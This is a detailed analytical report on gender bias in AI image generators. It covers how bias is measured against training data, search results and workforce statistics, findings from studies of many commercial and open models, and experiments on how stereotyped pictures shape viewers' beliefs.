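Stable Diffusion is an exception because its early versions learned from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* used it to compare the model's output with its training data for 62 occupations. For each one, the researchers took 500 training images whose captions mentioned the job. They then generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification as

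amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* is the percentage in the training images. For engineers, *T* was 25 and *G* was 10, which gives 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average over all jobs and prompts was 12.57 points, leaving out jobs where the training and generated images leaned towards opposite genders.

This is puzzling, because a model trained to imitate its data should roughly reproduce the data's proportions. The captions explain much of the discrepancy. About 60% of them stated the person's gender, and caption writers seem to do this more often when the gender is unexpected. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Among engineers, women appeared in 40% of the images whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. Test prompts don't mention gender,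 so the fair comparison is with the second group, and the model had not increased the imbalance already present there.

The same word could also mean different things in captions and prompts. In the captions, "president" could refer to the head of a company or a local business association, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced images of national leaders. The researchers therefore also selected the captions whose wording was closest to the prompts. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

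| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions closest to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Closest captions, without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |
| Training captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 points |

Matching captions to prompts removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The drop to 0.68 is not very impressive, because a caption such as "female mechanic" specifies the gender, and the generator drew the specified gender 98% of the time. The 2.05 figure is a better measure of which gender the model draws when none is specified.

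Some amplification remained, and its size depended on the prompt's wording. With the closest captions and no gender words, it was 1.11 points for the prompt asking for a face, which could be chance, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of", which is too large to be chance. The researchers suspect that subtler differences between captions and prompts caused the remaining amplification, but they can't rule out a contribution from CLIP, the separate model that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret text.

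The name "paradox" refers to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The effect is easy to miss, and three years later Smith and colleagues still cite the fall in the share of engineers who are women, from 25% to 10%, as a plain case of amplification.

The finding is good news about how the model learns, but nine in ten of the engineers a user gets are still men. A developer that used the matched captions as its pass mark would approve that result. The training data is therefore a poor baseline for deciding whether a product is ready, though it is useful for diagnosis. As a remedy, the paper suggests rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people really use.

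### Image search

People who needed a picture of a doctor usually used to search for one. If a generator shows fewer women than image search does, people who switch to it will see fewer women than before. Naik and Nushi made this comparison and concluded that generators were in many ways a step back from image search. DALL·E 2's pictures of chief executives and computer programmers showed almost no women.

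Image search has biases of its own, though. Naik and Nushi cite a study of 2015 search results, which found that if women held 50% of the jobs in an occupation, they would make up about 45% of the people in its image results. They also cite a follow-up that found women still under-represented in 2020. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), by contrast, found Google's image results representative of the population's gender balance. The studies' choice of jobs or counting methods could explain the difference. Search results also change whenever the search company adjusts its ranking, and they will increasingly include generated pictures, so a generator could end up being compared partly with its own output.

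### Targets chosen by users or communities

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) propose letting users choose the baseline. A user might ask for an even split, the make-up of a profession in the US, or some other mix. If the target needs statistics, a language model looks them up and provides sources and a confidence level. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the images between the prompts to match the target. For a target of 40% women, it would generate 40 of every 100 images from "a woman doctor" and 60 from "a man doctor".

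Nizam and Davis measured skin tone, but for gender they give only example pictures. Their main test used 36 prompts, 30 of them for jobs, and 6,600 images from a version of Stable Diffusion. Software sorted the faces into light, medium and dark, and the error was the sum of the squared differences between the target and actual shares. An error of 0 means a perfect match. With an even target, the error would be 0.67 if all the images fell into one group.

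With an even target, the average error for the jobs fell from 0.129 to 0.030. In high-status jobs, the share of people with the two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2% to 30%. Average errors also fell on three other generators, including DALL·E 2. Two older methods for adding diversity, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, did worse than no intervention because they made most of the people dark-skinned.

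Nizam and Davis also tried a moderately skewed target and an extreme one, and the output moved in the requested direction. None of the three targets matched real workforce figures, so the test doesn't show how closely the method could reproduce them. They say they aren't trying to determine the correct target.

User control is more useful to a designer who knows the audience and needs many pictures than to someone who types "a doctor" and wants one. Most users will probably never open a settings page, so the developer still has to choose a default. Nizam and Davis's own system defaults to an even split when it can't find reliable statistics.

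A developer can also consult communities, as Adobe did when it interviewed creative professionals from marginalised groups while working on Firefly. People who are used to being stereotyped may notice problems that a count would miss, but the developer still decides whom to ask and what to do when they disagree.

### Variety without a fixed target

A tester can also avoid setting a target percentage and only check that a generator doesn't always draw the same gender. OpenAI comes close to this position in its 2025 report on GPT-4o's image generation, where it wrote that its data "doesn't suggest there's a single 'correct' or ideal balance" of traits such as gender. It says it wants the model to reflect a relevant range of possibilities without always defaulting to the most common group. This check catches the most obvious failure, a generator that draws only men, without requiring agreement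 on the right percentage.

This test is also easy to pass, because one woman among 20 pictures is enough. OpenAI also reports Shannon entropy, but this reintroduces a target, because working to raise it, as OpenAI said it would, means moving towards parity. If women made up 87% of the nurses a generator drew, matching their share of US nurses, it would score only about 0.56 out of 1. OpenAI said it didn't expect its results to reach either extreme, but it didn't say where between them the results should fall.

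Variety can also be wrong for some prompts. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that methods for adding diversity often add it where it doesn't fit, especially in prompts about particular histories or cultures. The prompt "pope" doesn't mention gender, but every pope has been a man. Google's Gemini made a similar mistake with race in 2024 when it depicted America's Founding Fathers as Black. Semafor's *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* reported similar results from Firefly.

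### Accuracy and inequality

Every default involves a value judgement. A developer that leaves a trained model unadjusted accepts the gender balance of the pictures and captions on the web. Testers also make a value judgement when they pick a baseline. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), which compares generators with US census data, acknowledges that its score requires assumptions about the desired distribution.

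People who favour accuracy have good reasons. Many users want a picture that looks like the world they know, and they didn't ask the developer for an improved version. Pictures in which half of all pilots are women could also suggest that women are no longer underrepresented in the job, when they hold only 9% of pilot jobs in the US. Anyone who wants a different balance can ask for one.

Those who want defaults that don't repeat inequality reply that the statistics partly reflect whom employers hired and whom schools encouraged. A generator that copies them makes the results of past exclusion its default picture of a pilot. Few people would want generators to match the statistics in every case. Nizam and Davis use labour statistics for jobs but refuse to use arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime", because those records partly reflect how the police work. Someone could object to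 labour statistics on the same grounds, since they partly reflect how employers hire.

The two sides disagree less about current generators than this suggests. In the Bloomberg analysis, women made up 7% of the doctors Stable Diffusion drew. That is far below both parity and the US workforce share, and well below even Japan's 25%, so both sides would want more women in the pictures. They would start to disagree only once the generated share reached the US workforce share, which is about 39% for doctors and 16% for engineers.

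## What do independent studies find in images of people at work?

Since 2022, researchers outside the companies have counted the men and women in generated pictures of workers. Nearly all found that image generators show men in most jobs and women in nursing and care. They disagree about how strong this pattern is and whether it is weaker in newer models. Some of that disagreement comes from labelling software and the wording of prompts.

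### The first studies

In *DALL-Eval* (2022), Cho and colleagues tested four openly available models, including an early Stable Diffusion, and found that they had learned associations with gender and skin tone from captioned web images. In *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues found that ordinary prompts were enough to produce stereotypes, and argued that technical fixes alone wouldn't remove the harm. In *Stable Bias*, 40.1% of the job portraits fell into a group built mostly from prompts for White men or people of unstated gender.

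Naik and Nushi used 50 images per prompt and had three crowdworkers label each one. The share of women in each job tracked US labour statistics closely, with a correlation of 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The models had the order of the jobs roughly right, but very few jobs came within five percentage points of the real figure. The errors didn't all favour men, since Stable Diffusion drew too many women as pilots and police officers.

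The Stable Diffusion figure of 7% women among doctors comes from Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023). The reporters generated 300 images for each of 14 jobs, seven well paid and seven badly paid, and labelled every image by hand. They counted almost three men for every woman. Women were about 3% of the judges in the images, compared with 34% of judges in the US, and were over-represented in the low-paying jobs.

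The three-to-one ratio may overstate the skew for jobs. Bloomberg's 5,100 images included 900 for "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". If the ratio covers all the images and those 900 all showed men, the ratio for the jobs alone would be about 2.3 to one.

### Thirteen commercial models

These early studies mostly tested models that few people use now. In July and August 2025, Contreras tested 13 commercial models from eight companies, producing 965 images from 75 prompts. Contreras works for Aymara, whose software generated the prompts and scored the images, and argues that such tools are essential. This creates a commercial interest in finding that models need testing, though the paper publishes its results for each model.

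The table gives the percentage of images that showed men. It leaves out four models that are close variants of the ones listed.

| Model | Male-stereotyped jobs | Jobs with no strong association | Female-stereotyped jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% | 73.3% |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | 100% | 84% | 24% | 69.3% |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] (Black Forest Labs) | 100% | 80% | 28% | 69.3% |
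| Wan 2.2 Plus (Alibaba) | 92% | 88% | 24% | 68.0% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96% | 88% | 16% | 66.7% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96% | 44% | 16% | 52.0% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 44% | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| Titan v2 (Amazon) | 75% | 60% | 20% | 48.5% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 40% | 4% | 46.7% |
| All 13 models | 93.0% | 68.3% | 22.5% | 61.0% |
| US workforce | 81.1% | 49.8% | 17.0% | about 49% |

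The overall share of men, in the last column, is a poor guide to stereotyping. Gen-4's overall share is close to half, but the model followed gender stereotypes about jobs more closely than any other, with one man in 25 pictures of female-stereotyped jobs and one woman in 25 pictures of male-stereotyped ones.

GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4 scored the same on both groups of stereotyped jobs. They differed on jobs not strongly associated with either gender, where GPT Image 1 drew men for 22 of 25 jobs and Imagen 4 for 11. That gap is too large to be due to chance. A test using only stereotyped jobs, such as nursing and engineering, would have missed this difference.

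Most other differences between models are less certain. In a group of 25, each picture counts for four percentage points, so scores of 96% and 88% differ by only two pictures, too few to tell the models apart. The 13 models also aren't all independent. Imagen 4 and Imagen 4 Ultra had identical scores in all three groups, as did the two versions of FLUX1.1, probably because each pair has so much in common.

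Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes. The figures support this for male-stereotyped jobs, where men's share was 12 percentage points higher in the pictures than in the US workforce. For female-stereotyped jobs, the paper's text describes a shortage of men in the pictures, but its averages show that men were 22.5% of the people in the pictures and 17.0% of the workers. That would mean the models weakened the stereotype, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

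The largest excess of men, more than 18 points, was in the jobs that men and women do in similar numbers, so the models are better described as shifting every group of jobs towards men than as exaggerating stereotypes. This shift looks like an exaggerated stereotype in male-stereotyped jobs and partly cancels the stereotype in female-stereotyped jobs.

### Hundreds of jobs

Girrbach and colleagues found a similar imbalance with far more data. They tested five open models on 575 occupations, 365 of which had US figures for the share of women. For each of those 365, they checked whether the majority gender made up a larger share of the people in the images than of the workforce.

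| Model | Male-majority jobs where men's share grew | Female-majority jobs where women's share grew |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 86% | 61% |
| FLUX Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

All five models usually exaggerated a male majority. The two FLUX models also usually exaggerated a female majority, while the two Medium versions of Stable Diffusion more often reduced it. This table counts a job with a one-point shift the same as a job with a 40-point shift.

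The five models drew workers in most jobs as almost entirely male or almost entirely female. Averaged over the models, women made up about 96% of the people in nursing jobs, 90% in veterinary jobs and 86% in care jobs, but about 1% or less in installation, construction and vehicle jobs. Women are about 40% of US dentists, but three of the five models drew dentists as mostly women.

Girrbach and colleagues ranked occupations by the share of women in each model's images and found similar rankings across models, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.95. Larger models weren't noticeably less biased than smaller ones. A list of problem jobs found in one model is therefore a good starting point for testing another, though the exact percentages may differ.

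*T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025) used people instead of software to label its images, so errors in gender-recognition software can't explain its results. Nine men and women of different ethnic backgrounds judged 5,000 images of ten jobs from five open models, and the majority decided each label. Nurses and caregivers were women in all or nearly all the images from every model. Qwen-Image and Kandinsky 3.0 produced no images of women as chief executives.

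### Hospital jobs and the effect of an adjective

The hospital study, *Beyond the Prompt*, also used human labels. Its four authors sorted 15,000 images from six open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They covered five jobs and generated 100 images for each combination of model, job and wording. The basic wording was, for example, "a portrait of a surgeon", plus terms asking for realistic, high-quality photography. The table shows the percentage of men for that wording.

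| Model | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Surgeon | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 99% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 99% | 99% | 79% | 98% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97% | 84% | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 20% | 4% | 17% | 0% |

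Across all the wordings, the study generated 3,000 nurses, and none were men. About 13% of registered nurses in the US are men, so sampling error can't plausibly explain their absence.

FLUX.1-dev drew surgeons, paramedics and hospital directors mostly as women, which reversed the stereotype for those jobs, but it still followed the stereotype completely for nurses. Someone who checked only its surgeons might conclude that it had no gender stereotypes, or the opposite ones.

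The researchers then added one word before "portrait": "corporate", "neutral", "aesthetic" or "beautiful". They conclude that "corporate" pushes the pictures towards men and "beautiful" pushes them towards women. The results support the conclusion about "beautiful" well. Leaving out nurses, whose gender split never changed, the word lowered the share of men in 18 of the 24 pairs of model and job and raised it in none. Among the paramedics drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut the share of men from 79% to 21%.

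The finding for "corporate" is much weaker. Compared with the plain wording, it raised the share of men in seven pairs, lowered it in ten and made no difference in seven. Four of the seven increases came from FLUX.1-dev, where the share of men among surgeons rose from 17% to 67%. In HiDream's pictures of hospital directors, the share of men fell from 72% to 25%. Many of the other changes were only a few percentage points, which could easily be chance. Adding "corporate" to a prompt may well change the gender balance, but the direction depends on the model.

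### Are newer models fairer?

Most of these studies compare models released at around the same time, but *Newer Is Not Fairer* tested four generations of Stable Diffusion with the same prompts. The share of figures classed as men was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for version 2.1, 81.0% for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and 70.1% for version 3 Medium. The paper concludes that bias got worse and then partly improved, and that the popular SDXL was the most skewed version.

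All of these figures depend on DeepFace, the face classifier that often labels generated women as men. It classed between 35% and 42% of the nurses in each generation as men, including 40% of those from SDXL. But the hospital study looked at 500 nurses from SDXL and found no men, and Sufian and colleagues found almost none in their images of nurses. Girrbach and colleagues, who used a different labelling tool, found that about 96% of the people shown in nursing jobs were women across five models, including version 3 Medium.

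The gap of 40 points probably arose because DeepFace misread a large share of the women. The prompts and image sizes also differed, so SDXL could have drawn a few male nurses in one study and none in another, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers also ran DeepFace with a setting that makes it return a label even when it can't find a face, which could matter for nurses in masks or seen from a distance.

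The study's check of 50 images doesn't rule out that DeepFace misread many of the nurses. Because the study covers 20 jobs, a random sample of 50 would contain two or three nurses. If DeepFace misread 40% of the nurses, the check would turn up about one such mistake, and it found two disagreements in total.

DeepFace can't have misread 42% of the women drawn by version 3 Medium in every job. If it had, the true share of women would be about 94% across the ten historically female jobs but only about 14% among cleaners, so the other nine jobs would have to average more than 100%. Some of the people DeepFace identified as men in these jobs must therefore be men.

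Labelling error could account for the apparent improvement in the newest version. In the ten historically female jobs, the share classed as men fell about 20 points, from 65.5% for SDXL to 45.2% for version 3 Medium. If two models both drew 80% women in these jobs, the error rates that Doh and colleagues measured on versions 2.1 and 3.5 would produce an apparent drop of the same size. They didn't test SDXL or version 3 Medium, so this shows only that labelling error could be large enough to explain the drop.

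The results for historically male jobs are much more reliable. DeepFace classed 97% to 100% of the programmers as men in every version. Even if it misclassified half of the women as men, women would make up no more than about 6% of the programmers. The share of pilots classed as men rose from 80–88% in the earlier versions to 98% in version 3 Medium. If DeepFace is more accurate on faces from newer versions, that would have lowered the share, so the increase is probably real.

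Other comparisons don't settle whether newer models are less biased. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open models and found that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were relatively balanced by sex, though much less so by race. SDXL was therefore among the better models in that test, but *Newer Is Not Fairer* ranks it as the worst of four. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, report that general-purpose models are becoming less biased over time. But that trend isn't evidence about gender, because their prompts named 100 random objects and they counted it as bias when a model drew things the prompt hadn't asked for, such as a tree behind an apple.

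*Newer Is Not Fairer* also includes a small test of GPT Image 1, with 20 images for each of five jobs. Men were 80% of its programmers and 70% of its firefighters, lower shares than in any of the Stable Diffusion versions. All 20 of its construction workers were men. With so few images, each percentage could be off by about 20 points. GPT Image 1 and the other commercial models in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier, so the results may not describe the products people use at the end of 2026.

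### When studies of the same model disagree

In the hospital study, 80% of the hospital directors generated by FLUX.1-dev were women. In the test by Sufian and colleagues, only 3% of the chief executives it generated were women. Both studies used 100 images and had people label them, so neither faulty labeling software nor chance can explain the gap.

The jobs are different, and hospitals may have a stronger association with women than companies do. The wording also differed. Sufian and colleagues asked for "a photo of a corporate CEO", and the word "corporate" moved FLUX.1-dev towards men in all four hospital jobs where a shift was possible. A third study, *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025), used "A CEO in an office" and got 56% women from the same model, though from only ten images. To test which of these differences mattered, a developer could run all three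 prompts, with and without "corporate", on one copy of the model.

Raza and colleagues also found that 70% of the chief executives and 60% of the software engineers drawn by DALL·E 3 were women, but only 30% of the nurses. Seven women in ten images is compatible with a true share from about 35% to 93%, so these figures are too rough to show that DALL·E 3 reverses stereotypes. They are still surprising, because in *The Digital Mirror* DALL·E 3 drew very few women even in gender-balanced jobs.

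Prompt rewriting may be part of the explanation. Raza and colleagues tested five jobs, and in four of them 80% to 100% of DALL·E 3's figures looked Asian, although the prompts did not mention ethnicity. Training data alone seems unlikely to produce that, but a language model that added demographic details to the prompts could. Imagen 4 and Grok-2 gave more conventional results in the same test, with every nurse and teacher drawn as a woman and every software engineer as a man.

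### Work without a job title

A prompt can suggest a gender without naming a job. Most of Girrbach and colleagues' prompts described activities, places or objects, such as "a person is mowing the lawn" or "a person and a truck". They took the 1,405 activities from a collection of US crowdworkers' short descriptions of what they had recently been doing, so the list reflects ordinary life better than a researcher's guesses would.

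These are some of the average shares of women across the five models:

| Housework and care | Women | Paid work and money | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking after a baby | 88% | Teaching | 63% |
| Laundry | 68% | Writing | 59% |
| Washing dishes | 66% | Applying for a job | 46% |
| Cleaning the bathroom | 62% | Job interview | 41% |
| Mowing the lawn | 15% | Regular work | 34% |
| Working on the outside of the house | 5% | Making or worrying about money | 24% |

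The results for housework resemble the way American couples have traditionally divided it, but the models also showed one gender more often in chores that couples tend to share. For example, a study of household labour that Girrbach and colleagues cite lists making the bed as a shared chore, but women made up 65% of the people doing it in the pictures.

The results for paid work are probably more concerning for a developer. Someone illustrating an article about working life might type "a person at work" or "a person in a meeting", with no job title, and get mostly men. Prompts that named an office, a conference room or a podium also produced mostly men. The main exceptions were call centres and reception areas, where most US employees are women.

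Objects had a weaker effect than occupations. For the typical object, women appeared in about 40% of the pictures, and few objects produced only one gender. The share of women was 83% with underwear and swimwear and 21% with metal objects. A test built only from occupations would exaggerate how sharply these models divide people by gender overall, and would miss that they consistently show more men than women in scenes of ordinary work.

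### How men and women look in the same job

The evidence on depiction bias is thinner than the evidence on counts, and much of it comes from older models.

Age varies widely by job. In Naik and Nushi's study, at least 96% of the nurses, receptionists and administrative assistants that DALL·E 2 drew looked between 18 and 40, while at least 78% of its chief executives looked between 40 and 60. This fits a stereotype of young women assisting older men, but gender doesn't fully explain it, because the electricians looked as young as the nurses. To find out whether a generator makes women look younger, a tester would have to compare women and men in the same job.

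Personality words in a prompt also affect the gender of the people shown. When Naik and Nushi asked DALL·E 2 for an "intelligent", "rational" or "decisive" person, every figure was a man. Women were at least half of the figures for "affectionate", "warm" and "sensitive". Both words in "a decisive manager" could therefore push the images towards men, just as "beautiful" pushed the hospital portraits towards women.

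Smiling is the clearest difference in expression, as *The Digital Mirror* found. The paired pictures by Chakraborty and colleagues are the best evidence on posture and tasks. Clothing differs too. Naik and Nushi cite a study that counted items such as shirts and dresses in pictures of men and women and found that the clothing differed less between the two in DALL·E 2's pictures than in Stable Diffusion's.

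Generators also tend to make gender very obvious. *Beyond the Prompt* found no androgynous figures among its 15,000 pictures, and describes the people as having strongly marked sexual characteristics. Girrbach and colleagues once gave their labelling model "nonbinary" as an extra option, and it chose that label for 332 of about 5.7 million figures. The labelling model's tendency to avoid the label could account for some of this, but a user who wants a surgeon whose gender isn't obvious will probably struggle to get one.

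Some results show both gender and ethnic stereotypes. In Bloomberg's pictures, most of the social workers, fast-food workers and dishwashers were women with darker skin. Sufian and colleagues found that all of Kandinsky 3.0's caregivers were women and 75% were Black, although most of the people it depicted in other jobs were White. Separate counts of gender and ethnicity would show too many women and too many Black people among the caregivers, but not that they were the same people.

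Specifying the less usual gender in the prompt didn't always work on the older models. In Naik and Nushi's test, which labelled gender automatically, Stable Diffusion drew women in 60% of its pictures of "a male administrative assistant" and men in 24% of its pictures of "a female police officer". Some of these could be labelling errors, but 60% is too high for errors to be the main cause.

When the model did follow the prompt, its pictures of the gender less usual for the job were often less realistic as a set. Naik and Nushi compared them with real photographs from image search, using a score for how much two collections of images differ. DALL·E 2's pictures of men were closer to the real photographs for chief executives and roofers, while its pictures of women were closer for nurses and childcare workers. The score covers variety as well as quality, and lack of variety may be the main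 reason for the gap. For example, DALL·E 2's pictures of "a female announcer" mostly showed East Asian women and varied little.

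## Do stereotyped images change what viewers think?

A test might find men in 97% of a generator's pictures of programmers, but that doesn't show how the pictures affect people. Whether the skew is harmful depends partly on what counts as harm, and researchers use the word in two senses.

Representational harm is about how a system shows a group of people. It includes stereotyping a group, for example by showing women only as assistants, and leaving a group out. Someone who believes people are owed a fair depiction can object to a set of images with only male surgeons without knowing whether it changed any viewer's mind.

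The other kind of harm is an effect on what people believe or do. For example, an employer who has seen hundreds of pictures of male engineers might pass over a woman for an engineering job. Counting pictures can't show whether this happens, so researchers have to run experiments on viewers. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) links the two kinds of harm. Its definition of representational harm describes unfair depictions as affecting beliefs about a group and, through those beliefs, the group's status. Under that definition, evidence about viewers matters even to someone who cares mainly about fair depiction.

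### Experiments with generated pictures

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 100 headshots of financial managers. Raters classified 85% of them as White men, although women hold most of these jobs in the US.

The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, they saw six photographs of real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. Half then viewed the generated headshots, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, over another 100 rounds. The other half viewed fractals (abstract geometric patterns). Everyone then repeated the first task. The table shows how often they chose each kind of face.

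| Face chosen | Before headshots | After headshots | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| All women | 46.3% | 41.6% | 50.8% | 52.2% |

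The share of choices going to White men rose by 5.8 percentage points in the group that saw headshots and fell by 1.1 points in the other group. The difference of about seven points is slightly under half a standard deviation (an effect size of 0.46). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task replicated the finding.

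This result combines race and gender. In the last row of the table, which shows gender alone, women's share of the choices fell 4.7 points after the headshots and rose 1.4 points after the fractals. But White women's share barely fell, while Asian women's fell three points. Since the combined effect is only just distinguishable from chance, the effect for gender alone is less certain.

Each glimpse of the headshots lasted about as long as people look at a picture while scrolling on a phone. But across all rounds, participants saw 300 pictures of financial managers in two and a half minutes, which nobody does in ordinary life. They also knew that an AI system had generated the pictures to show financial managers, and they answered the same question before and after seeing them. Some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, while the other group, which saw fractals, had no such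 hint.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) used far fewer pictures. Participants saw six images of accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors, either all men or three men and three women. They then estimated what percentage of people in that job in the US are men. Compared with 135 people who saw no pictures, those who saw only men gave higher estimates and those who saw the balanced set gave lower ones.

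Before estimating, participants had to state the perceived gender of the person in each picture, which drew their attention to gender in a way that a magazine illustration wouldn't. AlDahoul and colleagues also describe the lower estimates as less biased, but for a job done mostly by men, a lower estimate could be less accurate.

The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had, but this made no significant difference to their answers. Several of the main experiments on viewers used pictures from image search, and this result suggests that their findings may carry over to generated ones.

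### What image search experiments add

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked people in the US to estimate the share of women in various jobs. Two weeks later, they showed the same people search results with an altered gender balance and immediately asked again. With all figures as percentages, the results fit this equation:

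later estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × earlier estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the search results

Someone who first estimated 30% would be expected to say about 32% after seeing results with 10% women, and about 35% after results with 50% women. The paper summarises the effect as a shift of about 7%, but an estimate would move by seven points only if the results changed from all men to all women. The participants' first estimates already tracked the real workforce closely, so they probably had little reason to trust a page of pictures over what they knew.

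People are easier to influence when they know nothing about the job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022), 130 Americans saw made-up pages of image results for four obscure jobs: chandler, draper, peruker (wig-maker) and lapidary (gem-cutter). Each page showed either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women. Participants then said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, and chose between a male and a female applicant based on their photographs.

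After the mostly male pages, 31% of the answers named a woman as the more likely worker, compared with 58% after the balanced pages. The study's test statistics imply that participants hired the woman about 39% of the time after the mostly male pages and 64% after the balanced ones. That is a very large effect, but the participants had almost no other information. A real employer would have a CV and an interview, and would usually know something about the job. Each participant also saw both kinds of page, so the balanced ones may have seemed to show more women than they did, which could explain why participants chose women more than half the time after seeing them.

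Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared pictures with text in *Online images amplify gender bias*. In their experiment, 423 Americans each used Google to look up either 22 jobs or unrelated things such as apples. The job group searched for either images or news text. After each search, participants rated the gender they associated with a job, from −1 for women to 1 for men.

Ratings in the image group were on average 0.06 further from zero than in either of the other groups. If the scale is read as percentages, that is three points further from an even split. The pictures participants found were more gendered than the texts by 0.42 on the same scale, about seven times the shift in their beliefs. Reading text had no significant effect, probably because texts often leave gender out.

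Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Someone who associates men with science tends to sort faster when words for men and words for science share a key. The image group showed a stronger association than the group that looked up unrelated things, but its difference from the text group could be due to chance. Guilbeault and colleagues call this result suggestive, partly because psychologists dispute how reliable the test is.

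### Pictures that contradict the stereotype

Another set of experiments, this time on generated images, used a similar test and got a different answer. Sim and colleagues ran three studies with 1,881 people in total. Participants believed they were evaluating a new image generator. They went through 12 job prompts, six for stereotypically male jobs such as physicist and six for stereotypically female ones such as nurse, and saw four pictures from Stable Diffusion XL for each. The researchers controlled the gender balance:

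- In one version, all four pictures showed the stereotypical gender.
- In another, three did, which is closer to what the model usually produces.
- A balanced version showed two women and two men for every job.
- A counter-stereotypical version showed only women as physicists and only men as nurses.

A comparison group saw only objects, such as books and phones. Everyone then took an implicit association test that measured how strongly they linked men with brilliance and women with friendliness.

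The counter-stereotypical pictures reduced the bias, but the balanced ones didn't. Neither stereotyped version increased it. Sim and colleagues suggest that the association was already strong before the experiment, so a few more stereotyped pictures may not have been enough to strengthen it.

The search experiments offer some support for this explanation. In the first hiring experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio, the mostly male pages left participants' assumption that the worker was a man roughly unchanged, and only the balanced pages shifted it. In a second experiment, with 137 people, pages with 70% women changed people's assumptions roughly three times as much as pages with 90% men, even though the male pages were more lopsided.

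These results are compatible with the finding on financial managers. Glickman and Sharot asked about the same job that the pictures showed, while the brilliance test measured whether pictures of a dozen jobs had changed a much broader belief about men and women. Stereotyped pictures could change what people think about a job without changing that broader belief. A developer who removes a stereotype from pictures of accountants may therefore change what people think about accountants but little else.

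Counter-stereotypical output isn't a practical default either, since it would be far from both parity and the real workforce. Fewer than 5% of participants preferred such pictures, and most wanted an accurate balance or a more equal one. The experiment also can't show which pictures caused the effect, because participants who saw women physicists always saw male nurses too.

### Users choose which pictures others see

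Someone who generates four pictures for a poster usually picks one, and the public sees only that one. Kay and colleagues asked participants to choose a search result to illustrate a job in a business presentation. Participants tended to choose a person of the majority gender in that job, even after the researchers allowed for how professional or competent the person looked. Participants also rated pages of results more highly when the pages matched the stereotype.

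*Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments in which 2,994 US adults chose among AI images. People made fewer biased choices when the options included fewer stereotyped images. Making people aware of the stereotypes wasn't enough to stop them choosing stereotyped images that seemed harmless. A developer therefore probably can't rely on warning users and has to change what the generator offers.

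Testers could therefore look at the sets of pictures users receive, as well as the overall percentages. If a product returns four pictures per request and 10% of its pictures of engineers show women, about two sets in three will contain no women. A user who would have chosen a picture of a woman won't see one in those sets without asking for it.

### What happens after the experiment

Almost all of these studies measured people's answers within minutes of exposure. The two-week gap in the study by Kay and colleagues came before participants saw the altered results, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated their implicit association test after three days, and only the image group still differed significantly from the people who had looked up unrelated things. They didn't report a similar follow-up for participants' stated beliefs.

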